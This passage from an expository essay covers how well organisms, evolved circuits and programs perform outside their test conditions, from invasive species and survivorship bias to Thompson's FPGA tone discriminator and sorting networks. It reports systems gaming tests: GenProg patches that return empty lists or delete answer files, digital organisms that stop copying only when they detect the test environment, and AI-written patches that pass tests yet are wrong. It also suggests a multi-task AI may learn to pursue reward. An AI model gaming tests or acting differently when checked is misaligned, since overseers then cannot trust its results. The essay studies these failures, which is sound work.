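Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, also found much higher success among mammals and birds than the tens rule predicts. The rule's estimate for the later step, from established to invasive, needed correcting too. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, note that it came from small groups of plants in Britain and Australia. They used records of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. According to a summary from NE CASC, a climate research centre in the northeastern United States, an average of 17–25% of established plants become invasive.

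A handful of animals may die out through bad luck or because they cannot find mates, so failure to establish does not always mean that the new conditions were unsuitable. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, which combined results from many kinds of plants and animals, found that success depends heavily on how many individuals arrive, and that the number matters most between 10 and 100. This probably explains part of the high success rate in weed control, where people deliberately release large numbers. Small groups sometimes succeed too. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades.

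The success rates may also overstate how well organisms cope with new conditions. People often choose species they expect to survive and release them in places that resemble their old home. Many failed arrivals leave no record. According to the National Academies report, thousands of foreign plant-eating insect species reach the United States every year, and few establish themselves. A rate based on all arrivals would be much lower than one based on known introductions.

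The zebra mussel's success in new places is not typical, but it isn't very rare either. Birds, amphibians and reptiles establish themselves in about half of recorded introductions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adapting to one place generally makes a species unable to survive elsewhere. But introductions of these groups fail about as often as they succeed, and insect introductions fail much more often. Knowing only that a species has done well at home therefore gives little reason to expect it to thrive in a new place.

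### Organisms, species and life as a whole

An individual organism is robust to a new condition if it keeps functioning under it. A species can survive even when nearly all its members die, as the yeast populations with a rewired gene did, and life as a whole can survive the loss of most species. Lehman and colleagues think even a full-scale nuclear war would be unlikely to end evolution on Earth.

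The variety of lineages mainly protects life as a whole. In the example of 100 lineages, at least one is almost certain to survive, but each has only a 10% chance. An individual gains nothing from having a distant relative that could cope. It benefits from diversify-and-filter only if past upheavals left its lineage with mechanisms that also work in the new upheaval.

Life as a whole has continued for billions of years, but the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct. Trilobites, a group of hard-shelled sea animals, lasted for more than 200 million years. Lehman and colleagues attribute their decline to predators such as early jawed fish, which moved and fed more efficiently. They argue that new adaptations in one lineage create unforeseen problems for others, and in this case the trilobites' long record of survival did not protect them.

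Zhou and colleagues suggest that a hazard's rarity can matter more than its violence. Microbes deep underground are sheltered from meteorite impacts and may even benefit from them, because impacts crack the crust, which can increase the flow of methane that some of these microbes feed on. On this view, large impacts threaten surface life partly because they are so rare that plants and animals have time between them to evolve ways of life that a large one would destroy. The idea is speculative, but it fits the allocation example, in which a very rare hazard receives very little protection.

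### What a long record of survival predicts

Lehman and colleagues say that diversify-and-filter relies on the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to outlast untested ones. Filtering can produce this effect. Suppose half of all lineages are hardy, with a 95% chance of surviving each upheaval, and half are fragile, with a 50% chance. A lineage picked at random has a 72.5% chance of surviving the next upheaval. After five upheavals, about 96% of the remaining lineages are hardy, and a random survivor has about a 93% chance of surviving the next one.

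Luck can produce equally impressive records of survival. Suppose 1,000 fish species live in separate places, and in each place an event that kills the local species happens on average once in 100 million years. After 400 million years, about 18 species will remain. They are no hardier than the species that died out, and each still has about a 1% chance of dying out in the next million years. Judging the hazard from the survivors alone would be *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that did not.

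Lehman and colleagues' examples of survivors include the coelacanth, a fish whose lineage has persisted for about 400 million years. The lineage's age alone doesn't show whether it was hardy or lucky. To find out, biologists would have to compare lineages that faced the same upheavals and check whether some trait was more common among the survivors than among those that died out. Zhou and colleagues cite a review which found that traits associated with extinction recur from one event to another when the causes are similar, and that many of these traits involve specialisation. This suggests that survival is not all luck, at least when upheavals have similar causes.

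A record of survival is more informative when the past tests resemble the next one. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* examined birds introduced to Taiwan. Species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59.0% chance of establishing, compared with 23.2% for the rest. Some may have succeeded because people released them more often or in larger numbers. Even so, previous invasions were the most important predictor in the analysis, and they resemble an introduction to Taiwan much more closely than long survival in a native range does.

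Long survival is therefore good evidence that a lineage can cope with hazards that recurred during that time, unless the relevant defences have since decayed through disuse. It is weaker evidence about new hazards. Mayflies, for example, are an older group than the dinosaurs and outlived them, but they lay their eggs on asphalt. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the new hazard does familiar damage or calls for abilities that the old ones also required.

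## What testing under varied conditions adds

A solution that has done well for a long time in one kind of environment may depend on an accidental feature of it. Changing the conditions can eliminate such a solution, because it does badly wherever that feature is missing. The solutions that remain tend to rely on features that all the tested conditions share.

The example from Ferretti and colleagues can show how much testing under varied conditions helps. It has a shared signal of strength 2 and a separate signal of strength 5 for each environment. A detector's score is the sum, over the signals present, of each signal's strength times the detector's sensitivity to it, and the squares of the detector's sensitivities must add up to 1. If selection maximises the average score over K equally common environments, the best detector scores √(4 + 25/K) in each of them and 4/√(4 + 25/K) in a new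 environment.

| Environments tested | Score in those environments | Score in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.39 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 1.94 |

As K grows, each environment's own signal matters less to the average, so the best detector relies more on the shared signal and does better in new environments but worse in familiar ones. Repeating the same environments would change neither score. The benefit also disappears if the new environment lacks the shared signal, because all these detectors then score 0.

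Testing an evolved circuit on several chips can reveal that it depends on the quirks of one chip, but not that it depends on something all the chips share. Similarly, an AI system trained on many tasks may learn to pursue reward, because every task provides it.

### More tests of the same kind

Ashlock, Blankenship and Gandrud, in *A Note on General Adaptation in Populations of Painting Robots*, varied the number of test cases but not their kind. Two virtual robots with different colours of paint share a floor of 12 by 12 squares. They take turns to move, and each scores a point for every square that ends up in its colour. A test case is a random starting position and direction for each robot.

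The researchers evolved populations for 200 generations with 1, 3, 5 or 12 test cases per evaluation, doing 100 runs for each number. They then took the best robot from every run and made the four groups compete in 400 cases per pairing. Robots evolved with 12 cases did significantly better than those evolved with 3, but not significantly better than those evolved with 5. Using 12 cases takes 2.4 times as much simulation as using 5, so the researchers chose 5.

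Extra cases of this kind mainly reduce the effect of luck on a robot's score. As in the Occam bound, they make the result more reliable for the mix of cases tested. Even many more of them would not show how a robot copes with furniture, because every floor was empty.

A second experiment matched the best robots from generation 500 of 400 populations against the best from generation 5,000. The later robots won by 67.4 squares to 61.5, even though average scores within each population had levelled off by about generation 50. A robot's score against its own population can stay level while it improves, because its opponents are improving too. Nearly all the opponents in this experiment came from populations the robots had never encountered, so they provided new tests within the same game, but the better robots took ten times as many generations to evolve.

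### Robots whose bodies changed

Bongard (2011) used different kinds of test in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*. Simulated robots with four or six legs had to reach a light 20 metres away. Their neural network controllers evolved, but Bongard programmed the changes in their bodies.

In the main version, each robot began with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller succeeded, evolution continued with robots that grew their legs sooner, and eventually with robots that had legs from the start. In another version, robots had legs throughout the experiment. In three more, the legs changed angle instead of growing, or the body changed only between generations. Bongard ran 100 trials for each combination of two robots, five versions and five positions of the light, 5,000 in total.

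Growing legs during life helped successful controllers evolve faster in six-legged robots at all five positions of the light, and in four-legged robots at the hardest one. Bongard then tested each final controller 100 times in the final body while applying small random disturbances. Controllers whose ancestors had evolved in bodies that grew legs lost less of their performance. The controllers did not evolve further during these tests, so the benefit was immediate.

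Variety did not always help. When bodies changed from eel-like to legged only between generations, evolution took longer than when bodies did not change. Each new body suddenly altered the sensor readings that a given movement produced, so the controllers had to relearn the task. Robots that grew legs during life had already gone through the intermediate bodies.

Bongard suggests that changing bodies forced controllers to work with a wider range of relations between movements and sensor readings. In *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart*, MacIver gives the example of a push on a robot's back, which can splay its legs and make it move more like a salamander. A controller whose ancestors had worked in such a body can keep going. On this account, the new disturbances had some of the same effects as the earlier changes in body shape.

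Another possible explanation is the gait of the robots with legless ancestors. They kept using their spines to move forward and relied less on their legs, and this gait may be harder to disrupt. The experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of starting without legs. Later work on other robots has also given mixed results. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* describes two studies of robots that changed during their lifetimes, and only one found that these changes improved the robots' ability to evolve.

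The changing bodies reduced the number of controllers evolution had to try, but Bongard had to design a suitable sequence of bodies, and each trial could use up to 30 hours of computer time. Neither Bongard nor Ashlock and colleagues compared many tests of one kind with the same number of tests of different kinds, so their results do not show how best to divide a fixed budget. However, the results from the painting robots suggest that after a few tests of one kind, more of the same kind may add little.

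### New goals built from familiar parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, varied the goal itself. They evolved populations of 5,000 simulated circuits, each with four inputs, one output and up to 12 logic gates. Fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which the circuit gave the right output. The main goals were

G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

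G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

XOR is true when two inputs differ, and EQ is true when they are the same. Some populations evolved toward G1 for 100,000 generations. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations. Each change replaced one XOR with EQ or the reverse, so the goals were different combinations of the same subgoals.

The researchers also evolved RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. The fixed goal was the cloverleaf shape of a natural RNA with 76 units. The changing goals had an open loop in place of one of the cloverleaf's hairpins, which are folded sections with paired sides. Each population had 500 sequences, and a standard program predicted how each sequence would fold.

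After a few thousand generations, populations evolved under changing goals could usually reach a goal they had evolved towards before with one or two mutations, often within one generation. Populations that had evolved towards only one goal needed about 12 times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

The circuits that evolved with changing goals had separate modules for the subgoals. A mutation at one of a few key positions could turn an XOR module into an EQ module without changing the rest of the circuit. On average, a mutation in one module changed about 1% of the outputs in other modules, compared with 4% in circuits that had evolved towards a fixed goal.

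Parter and colleagues tested adaptation to new goals by mixing equal numbers from the two kinds of population and recording whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, circuits that had evolved under changing goals won about 75% of the contests. They won about 70% when one subgoal was new. When the goal was a randomly chosen function, each side won about half.

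Every goal in the first two tests can be computed by processing x and y together, processing w and z together, and then combining the two results. A random function usually cannot be divided in this way, so circuits built around that division have no advantage.

RNA that had evolved under changing goals won about 68% of contests over new combinations of familiar parts, but had no significant advantage when one part of the shape was new. Parter and colleagues suggest that this is because any RNA with the target shape has separate parts, whatever its history. A circuit can compute G1 without separate modules, so changing goals affected the structure of circuits more than that of RNA.

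Changing goals at random did not work. Populations that alternated between unrelated goals usually found no design that could adapt quickly to both. Some pairs of unrelated goals happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart. In those cases, populations could return quickly to either goal but adapted very poorly to new ones.

### Readiness to adapt is not immediate performance

Whatever goals its ancestors faced, a circuit that computes G1 perfectly gives the right answer for only 8 of the 16 input combinations under G2, which is no better than guessing. Evolving under changing goals makes a mutated descendant more likely to succeed, much as in the simulated embryos of Kouvaris and colleagues. A population can benefit if it survives long enough to produce that descendant, but a single circuit that had to meet the new goal immediately would fail.

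The adaptable circuits usually contained more gates than the task required and were less robust to mutations, since mutations could easily change what they did. When the goal stopped changing, their ability to adapt declined within a few tens of generations. Parter and colleagues say that even a slight advantage for small circuits is enough to cause this. But in the experiment they show, each gate above ten reduced fitness by 0.2, on a scale where a perfect circuit scores 1, so the decline might be slower with a weaker penalty.

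### How often the environment changes

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied the effect of the timing of environmental change. They used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Environment A rewarded three logical tasks with extra computing time and penalised three others, and environment B did the reverse, so no program could do well in both.

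Populations of up to 22,500 programs evolved for about 30,000 generations. The researchers then took the most common program from each population and made every version of it with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly suited to the environment that the original program was not adapted to.

| Environment during evolution | Median number of suitable mutants |
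|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Alternating every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating every 30 generations | about 45,800 |
| Random rewards, changing every 30 generations | 16 |

Alternating every three generations did not produce this large supply of useful mutants. The low figure for random rewards is partly due to the measure, which covers only one exact set of tasks out of 64, so it would miss a program that had become slightly better prepared for many of the others.

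Kumawat and colleagues next gave the evolved programs 127 tasks that none of their ancestors had met. With a fixed mutation rate, the programs' evolutionary history made no significant difference to how many tasks their descendants learned. Having mutants useful for A and B did not help with unrelated tasks, just as changing goals did not help the circuits with random functions.

The results differed when mutation rates could also evolve. In one set of runs, the rate ended about 125 times higher in populations that alternated every 30 generations than in those that stayed in A. Programs from the alternating populations later learned a median of 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for those from populations that alternated fastest. When the researchers gave these mutation rates to programs that had evolved with a fixed rate, the differences reappeared, so the advantage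 came from the mutation rate rather than from anything the programs had learned about A and B. A high rate helps a population try more variants but also produces more defective offspring.

The university press release *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (Cowing, 2025) quotes Luis Zaman, who led the study, as saying that later evolution did not seem to erase this readiness. The circuits lost theirs within tens of generations, but the two experiments differed in important ways. The Avida programs had a fixed length, so they could gain nothing by becoming shorter, and their environments kept alternating. Even so, programs whose environment changed every 300 generations had only a tenth as many suitable mutants as those whose environment changed every 30.

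Living bacteria have evolved a similar readiness. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett and colleagues required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to mutate back and forth between two states. Successful lineages replaced those that failed. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene that acted as a reversible switch. According to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, this part of the DNA mutated up to 10,000 times as often as in the original lineage. Because only this part mutated faster, the bacteria avoided most of the harm that such a high rate would cause across the whole genome. But the faster mutation prepared them only for one particular change, not for new conditions in general.

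### When variety produces a generalist

A generalist, a design that does well in all the tested conditions, can evolve only if such a design is possible. G1 and G2 require opposite outputs for half of the input combinations, so no circuit can satisfy both unless it has another input that indicates the current goal. Organisms often have such a cue. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* describes how *E. coli* prepares for maltose when it encounters lactose, because maltose usually follows lactose in the gut. The bacteria lose this response in laboratories where the two sugars do not occur in that order. Without a reliable cue, a population may have to switch between specialists by mutation.

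Selection can also fail to produce a generalist even when one is possible. Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, simulated antibodies that evolved against two strains of a virus. Many more antibodies bound only one strain than bound both. When the strains alternated quickly, populations usually died out before a generalist appeared. When they alternated slowly, generalists appeared but had time to mutate back into specialists. An intermediate speed was the best fixed speed, but a schedule that began slowly and shortened each interval to five-sixths of the previous one did better, because it first gave generalists time to evolve and then eliminated specialists.

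The similarity of the conditions also matters. Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, modelled pairs of environments in which some gene effects stayed the same and the rest reversed. If too few stayed the same, no design was the best among its close variants in both environments, so there were only specialists. If nearly all stayed the same, generalists were common, but changing the environment did little to move a population away from a poorer design. Alternation helped most at intermediate similarity. Using antibody sequences from an HIV patient, Sachdeva and colleagues also found that alternating the strains became less effective when the similarity between the two sets of specialists was artificially raised from 0.43 to 0.78 (1 is the maximum).

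Varied conditions can also produce a design that is mediocre in all of them, like the compromise body that evolved when Kouvaris and colleagues changed targets every two generations. Selection for a compromise can also depend on whether the conditions occur side by side or in turn. In the egg-laying example, laying two eggs did better when half of all nests had a predator nearby, but laying one egg, the steadier choice, did better when predators came to every nest in half of the years.

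## Evolved circuits and programs outside their test conditions

Engineers who evolve a circuit or a program choose the tests and can later run the result in other conditions to see where it fails, whereas nobody has a full record of the conditions in which natural selection tested an organism's ancestors. Even the engineers' record of the test conditions can be incomplete, because a circuit on a laboratory bench also responds to the room's temperature and to nearby equipment.

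### Thompson's tone discriminator

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles per second) from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can reconfigure and connect in different ways. He allowed the circuit only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock or outside component to time the signal. Thompson recalls in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought the task impossible within these limits. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 100,000 times as long.

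A string of 1,800 bits described each configuration. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip and fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Fitness depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating selected parents.

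The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650 the best circuit responded differently to the two tones, and at around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared from its output. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered to the final circuit. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Digital designers normally exclude such effects, but nothing in this experiment stopped evolution from using them. Researchers later simulated the circuit's logic and then built it from separate chips, but neither copy worked.

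The table shows how the circuit performed in conditions that its ancestors had and had not met.

| Condition | Met during evolution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 kHz, at about 26–36 °C | Yes | No errors |
| Other tones from 0.6 to 1.6 kHz | No | Steady 0 volts, as for 1 kHz |
| Other tones from 4.5 to 31 kHz | No | Steady 5 volts, as for 10 kHz |
| Tones between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz | No | Rapid switching between 0 and 5 volts |
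| One pulse instead of a continuous tone | No | Correct response to its length |
| 23.5 °C | No | Brief errors on the 1 kHz tone |
| 43 °C | No | Brief errors on the 10 kHz tone |
| Another area of the same chip | No | Fitness about 7% lower |
| Another chip of the same model | No | Worse performance |

The circuit can measure time only by how its components respond, which depends on temperature. Heating or cooling the chip therefore shifts the band of frequencies in which the output switches back and forth. At 31 °C both test tones are well outside that band, so errors begin only when the shift is large enough to bring one of the tones into it.

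The two tones that Thompson used fit both the task of separating low tones from high ones and the task of detecting only 10 kHz. The circuit's result for new frequencies counts as success only for the first task. For the second, its steady 5 volts at 20 kHz would be a false alarm.

He tested the effect of position by loading the whole final population onto another part of the chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, the best circuit again got worse and another worked perfectly. Although any single circuit could get worse after a move, the population's variety protected it, as with lineages that fail for different reasons.

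### Oscillators that depended on their surroundings

Paul Layzell, who worked with Thompson, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), one circuit produced the right output by acting as a radio and picking up the hum of a nearby computer, rather than generating a signal itself. The computer was an unintended part of every test, and such a circuit would have no signal to pass on if the computer were switched off.

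*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports circuits that oscillated at a multiple of the target frequency. This showed up in the measurement as the target frequency, much as a fast-turning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The frequency also varied with temperature and between pieces of silicon.

This line of research nearly stopped when Thompson's type of chip went out of production, because makers of later chips kept their configuration formats secret. Other researchers later worked out the format of one modern chip, and Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* to evolve a circuit that produced a set number of pulses per second. The circuit reached the maximum score in fewer than 100 generations. When they loaded the same configuration onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and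 the third gave a signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz.

Temperature also had large effects. Heating the original chip to about 62 °C raised the output frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the circuit recovered once the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working, by which time the chip was close to its usual temperature.

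For comparison, Whitley and colleagues designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring in which each cell triggers the next. On four chips it ran at 9.37, 9.50, 9.54 and 9.91 MHz. The chips therefore differed in speed by about 6%, which changed the ring's frequency but did not stop it from oscillating. Some similarly small difference apparently stopped the evolved circuit on two of the chips.

### Testing on several chips at once

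Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. *On Evolvable Hardware*, by Gordon and Bentley, reports that he tried a version of this in 1998. He first specified an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which a device must work. It covered temperature, supply voltage, variations in manufacture, packaging, surrounding electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of tone discriminators further on five chips kept at the limits of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

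Testing at the limits is efficient if behaviour changes steadily between them. In the tone discriminator, heat moves the switching band up and cold moves it down, so a circuit that works at both extremes will probably work in between. But seven features with two limits each give 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five of these at a time, so a circuit could still fail in a combination that none of the chips represented.

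Thompson and Layzell tried a stricter form of selection in 2000. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, explain that each candidate ran on four chips at once and received the score of its worst one:

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Here E₁ to E₄ are the scores on the four chips, with a penalty for an output that kept switching during a constant tone. A circuit that scores 1 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth averages 0.8, so it ranks above a circuit that scores 0.7 on all four. Using the worst score reverses the ranking, because the first circuit then gets 0.2 and the second 0.7. The evolved circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature.

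Candidates could also use or ignore a 6 MHz clock signal, and the evolved circuit used it. Gordon and Bentley report that a standard digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, though nothing in the experiment required a digital design. A clock provides nearly the same timing on every chip, so varied tests tend to favour circuits that use it. But these tests could not show how the circuit would behave at a different clock speed.

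Another approach uses a separate circuit for each part of the temperature range. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate, a circuit whose output should be on only when both inputs are on. The gate evolved at 27 °C, and its false responses grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. Researchers then evolved a different gate for 180 °C. Covering a wide range this way requires a reliable way to switch between circuits, which adds another part that can fail.

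Researchers can also include broken components in the tests. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022) describes circuits for computing square roots and logarithms that evolved to withstand component failures. Evolution sometimes includes such tests by accident. Thompson examined an evolved robot controller that kept its rules in a memory chip, with one genetic bit for each bit of memory, so a mutation had the same effect as a memory fault. The controller was quite robust to these faults, but it is unclear how much of this robustness came from evolution, because he could not easily produce comparable controllers by any other method.

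### Why short tests miss slow faults

The circuit that Whitley and colleagues evolved was unreliable even on its own chip at its usual temperature. It produced exactly the target number of pulses in one-second tests, but over longer periods the count strayed from the target by up to 100 pulses per second. On an oscilloscope, the output was a high voltage with irregular dips, because the test had counted pulses without checking that they were evenly spaced.

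Other faults take much longer to appear. Components drift as they age, and even a simple circuit can run normally for a long time before its own dynamics shift it to a different pattern. Suppose a fault occurs at random about once an hour. The probability that a test lasting t hours catches it is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which is only 0.14% for a five-second test. To reach 95%, the test would have to last three hours. Thompson's experiment involved about 250,000 tests, so at three hours each it would have taken about 86 years on one chip.

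More short tests help detect random faults, but not faults that need time to build up. Thompson reset the chip before each test, so the tests would never have revealed a fault that appeared only after ten minutes of running.

Understanding how a circuit works can partly make up for limited testing. Whenever the input to the tone discriminator is high, its logic forces all the feedback loops into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Because this resets the circuit in every cycle, errors are very unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next, even over years of operation that nobody has observed.

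This explanation does not account for how the circuit responds correctly to the length of a pulse when all its components seem to be inactive during the pulse. Researchers ruled out most explanations and guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge. Without knowing which part, they could not predict how ageing would affect it.

### Circuits evolved on part of a truth table

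For a digital circuit without memory or feedback, a truth table lists the correct output for every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers has six input bits, so its table has 64 rows, which a computer can check almost instantly. The table for a circuit with 80 input bits has 2⁸⁰ rows, and checking them all at a million tests per second would take about 38 billion years.

Julian Miller and Peter Thomson investigated whether a three-bit multiplier could evolve from only some of the 64 rows of its truth table. Gordon and Bentley report that no general solution appeared. If the tests leave out ten rows, each with a six-bit product, then 60 output bits are untested and 2⁶⁰ different tables agree with every test. Only one of those tables is multiplication, and the method did not favour it over the others.

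Miller and Thomson also tried a new random set of rows in every generation, so that every row would eventually be included. This failed too, and Gordon and Bentley infer that evolution had little memory in this problem. A likely reason is that a mutation that spoils the answer to one row does no harm in generations that omit that row, so circuits could lose old answers as fast as they gained new ones.

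Square roots were easier, and some acceptable circuits evolved from incomplete tables when the missing rows mainly tested the low-order bits, where a mistake makes the answer only slightly inaccurate. Iwata and colleagues improved the performance of evolved pattern recognisers on new inputs by favouring small circuits, which is consistent with the Occam bound.

Five chips were enough to produce robust circuits because chips of the same model differ only slightly and temperature changes their behaviour gradually, so performance in a few conditions is informative about performance in similar ones. In multiplication, changing one input bit can change most of the answer, so even many rows of a table could not produce a multiplier. For instance, the product of 7 and 7 is 110001 in binary, while the product of 7 and 6 is 101010.

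### Program repairs that pass the tests

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. In automated program repair, software changes a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. The GenProg system does this through mutation and selection, and measures a variant's fitness by the number of tests it passes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results, including several from program repair. In one, the repair system GenProg was given a faulty program for sorting lists of numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, scoring software compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which the software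 gave full marks to that variant and all the others. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

These repairs were wrong even on the inputs in the tests, because the tests measured the wrong thing. A patch can also give the right output in every test and be wrong elsewhere. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) studied both problems in GenProg's published results, in which its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi and colleagues found that only 18 of the 55 had a patch that gave the right output in all the tests, partly because some testing scripts had not checked the output properly. Only two of the 55 had a correct patch.

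Most of the patches only removed functions from the program. If a program crashes in a feature that no other test uses, deleting the feature stops the crash without failing any test. To show how little the tests required, Qi and colleagues built a repair system that could only delete functions. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested automated repair on bugs in small programs written by students. Each program had two independent sets of tests. GenProg and a similar tool generated patches using the first set, and the study evaluated those patches on the second. The patches were unlikely to increase the share of the second set that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Patches were better when the first set exercised more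 of the program. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students.

Language models write better patches than these early tools, but a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined AI-written patches for real bug reports. About 8% of the patches that counted as correct failed other tests written by the software's developers. About 30% of those that passed behaved differently from the human repair on some input. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, but the researchers inspected the differing patches and found that more than a quarter were certainly wrong.

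### Tests that differ from use

Some of the results Lehman and colleagues collected arose because the test differed from the real task. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers always alternated food and poison, and the networks that evolved ate every second item and ignored nearly all information about the items themselves. Presenting the items in random order removed this cue.

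A simulator can also contain errors that do not exist in the real world. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously quickly. In the simulator, numbers too large to store rolled over to zero. The evolved software exploited this error, so its high scores were no evidence that it could stop a real aircraft safely.

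In an experiment with digital organisms, Charles Ofria tried to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs but to copy at full speed elsewhere.

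Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed such a task half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, could still benefit from the task later. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

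The collection's organisers chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such failures happen in many kinds of system but can't be used to estimate how often they happen. In most of these cases, researchers found the failure by watching what the evolved system did, because its excellent score gave no sign of a problem.

### When a finite set of tests covers every input

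For some designs, passing a limited set of tests guarantees correct answers on all other inputs. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparisons between numbered positions in a list. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if the larger one comes first. Under the *0-1 principle*, a network that correctly sorts all 2ⁿ lists of n zeros and ones also sorts every list of n numbers.

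Any network that fails to sort some list of numbers must also fail on some list of zeros and ones. If the network fails on a list, it leaves a larger number a directly before a smaller number b. Replacing each number in the original list with 1 if it is at least as large as a, and with 0 if it is smaller, never reverses the order of two numbers. The network therefore moves the zeros and ones in the same way as it moved the original numbers, apart from swaps between equal values, which make no difference. Since a becomes 1 and b becomes 0, the network also leaves a 1 before a 0.

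A sorting network for three numbers might compare positions 1 and 2, and then positions 2 and 3. This network correctly sorts seven of the eight lists of zeros and ones, but it turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1. The same flaw makes it turn 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again at the end corrects both errors.

If the tests had left out the list 1, 1, 0, the faulty network would have passed them all. More generally, for every unsorted list of zeros and ones, there is a network that fails on that list but sorts all others of the same length. Tests can therefore guarantee that a network sorts correctly only if they include all 2ⁿ − n − 1 unsorted lists of length n.

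The 0-1 principle cuts the number of tests needed to check a sorting network for 16 numbers from about 21 trillion, one for each order of 16 different numbers, to 65,536, one for each list of 16 zeros and ones. Even that was a lot to run on every candidate in 1990, when Daniel Hillis evolved such networks in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*. He used small sets of tests, which also evolved and gained fitness when networks failed them. His best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best that people had designed. Selection used only some of the possible tests, but running all 65,536 on a finished network could show whether it sorted every list correctly.

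The principle depends on the network's fixed structure. An ordinary program could sort every list of zeros and ones and still return a wrong answer whenever the input contains a 7.

### From small cases to a proof

Mathematicians often want a construction that works for every whole number n, but they can test only some values. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs by having a language model propose changes and keeping those that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. In one mode, they asked it for a program that would work for any n and scored the program on a limited range of values. Sometimes the resulting program revealed a general formula.

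Success on small values can be misleading even when the formula is short. Place n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside the circle, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at one spot. For one to five points the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests 2ⁿ⁻¹. With six points there are 31 regions, not 32. The correct formula is longer:

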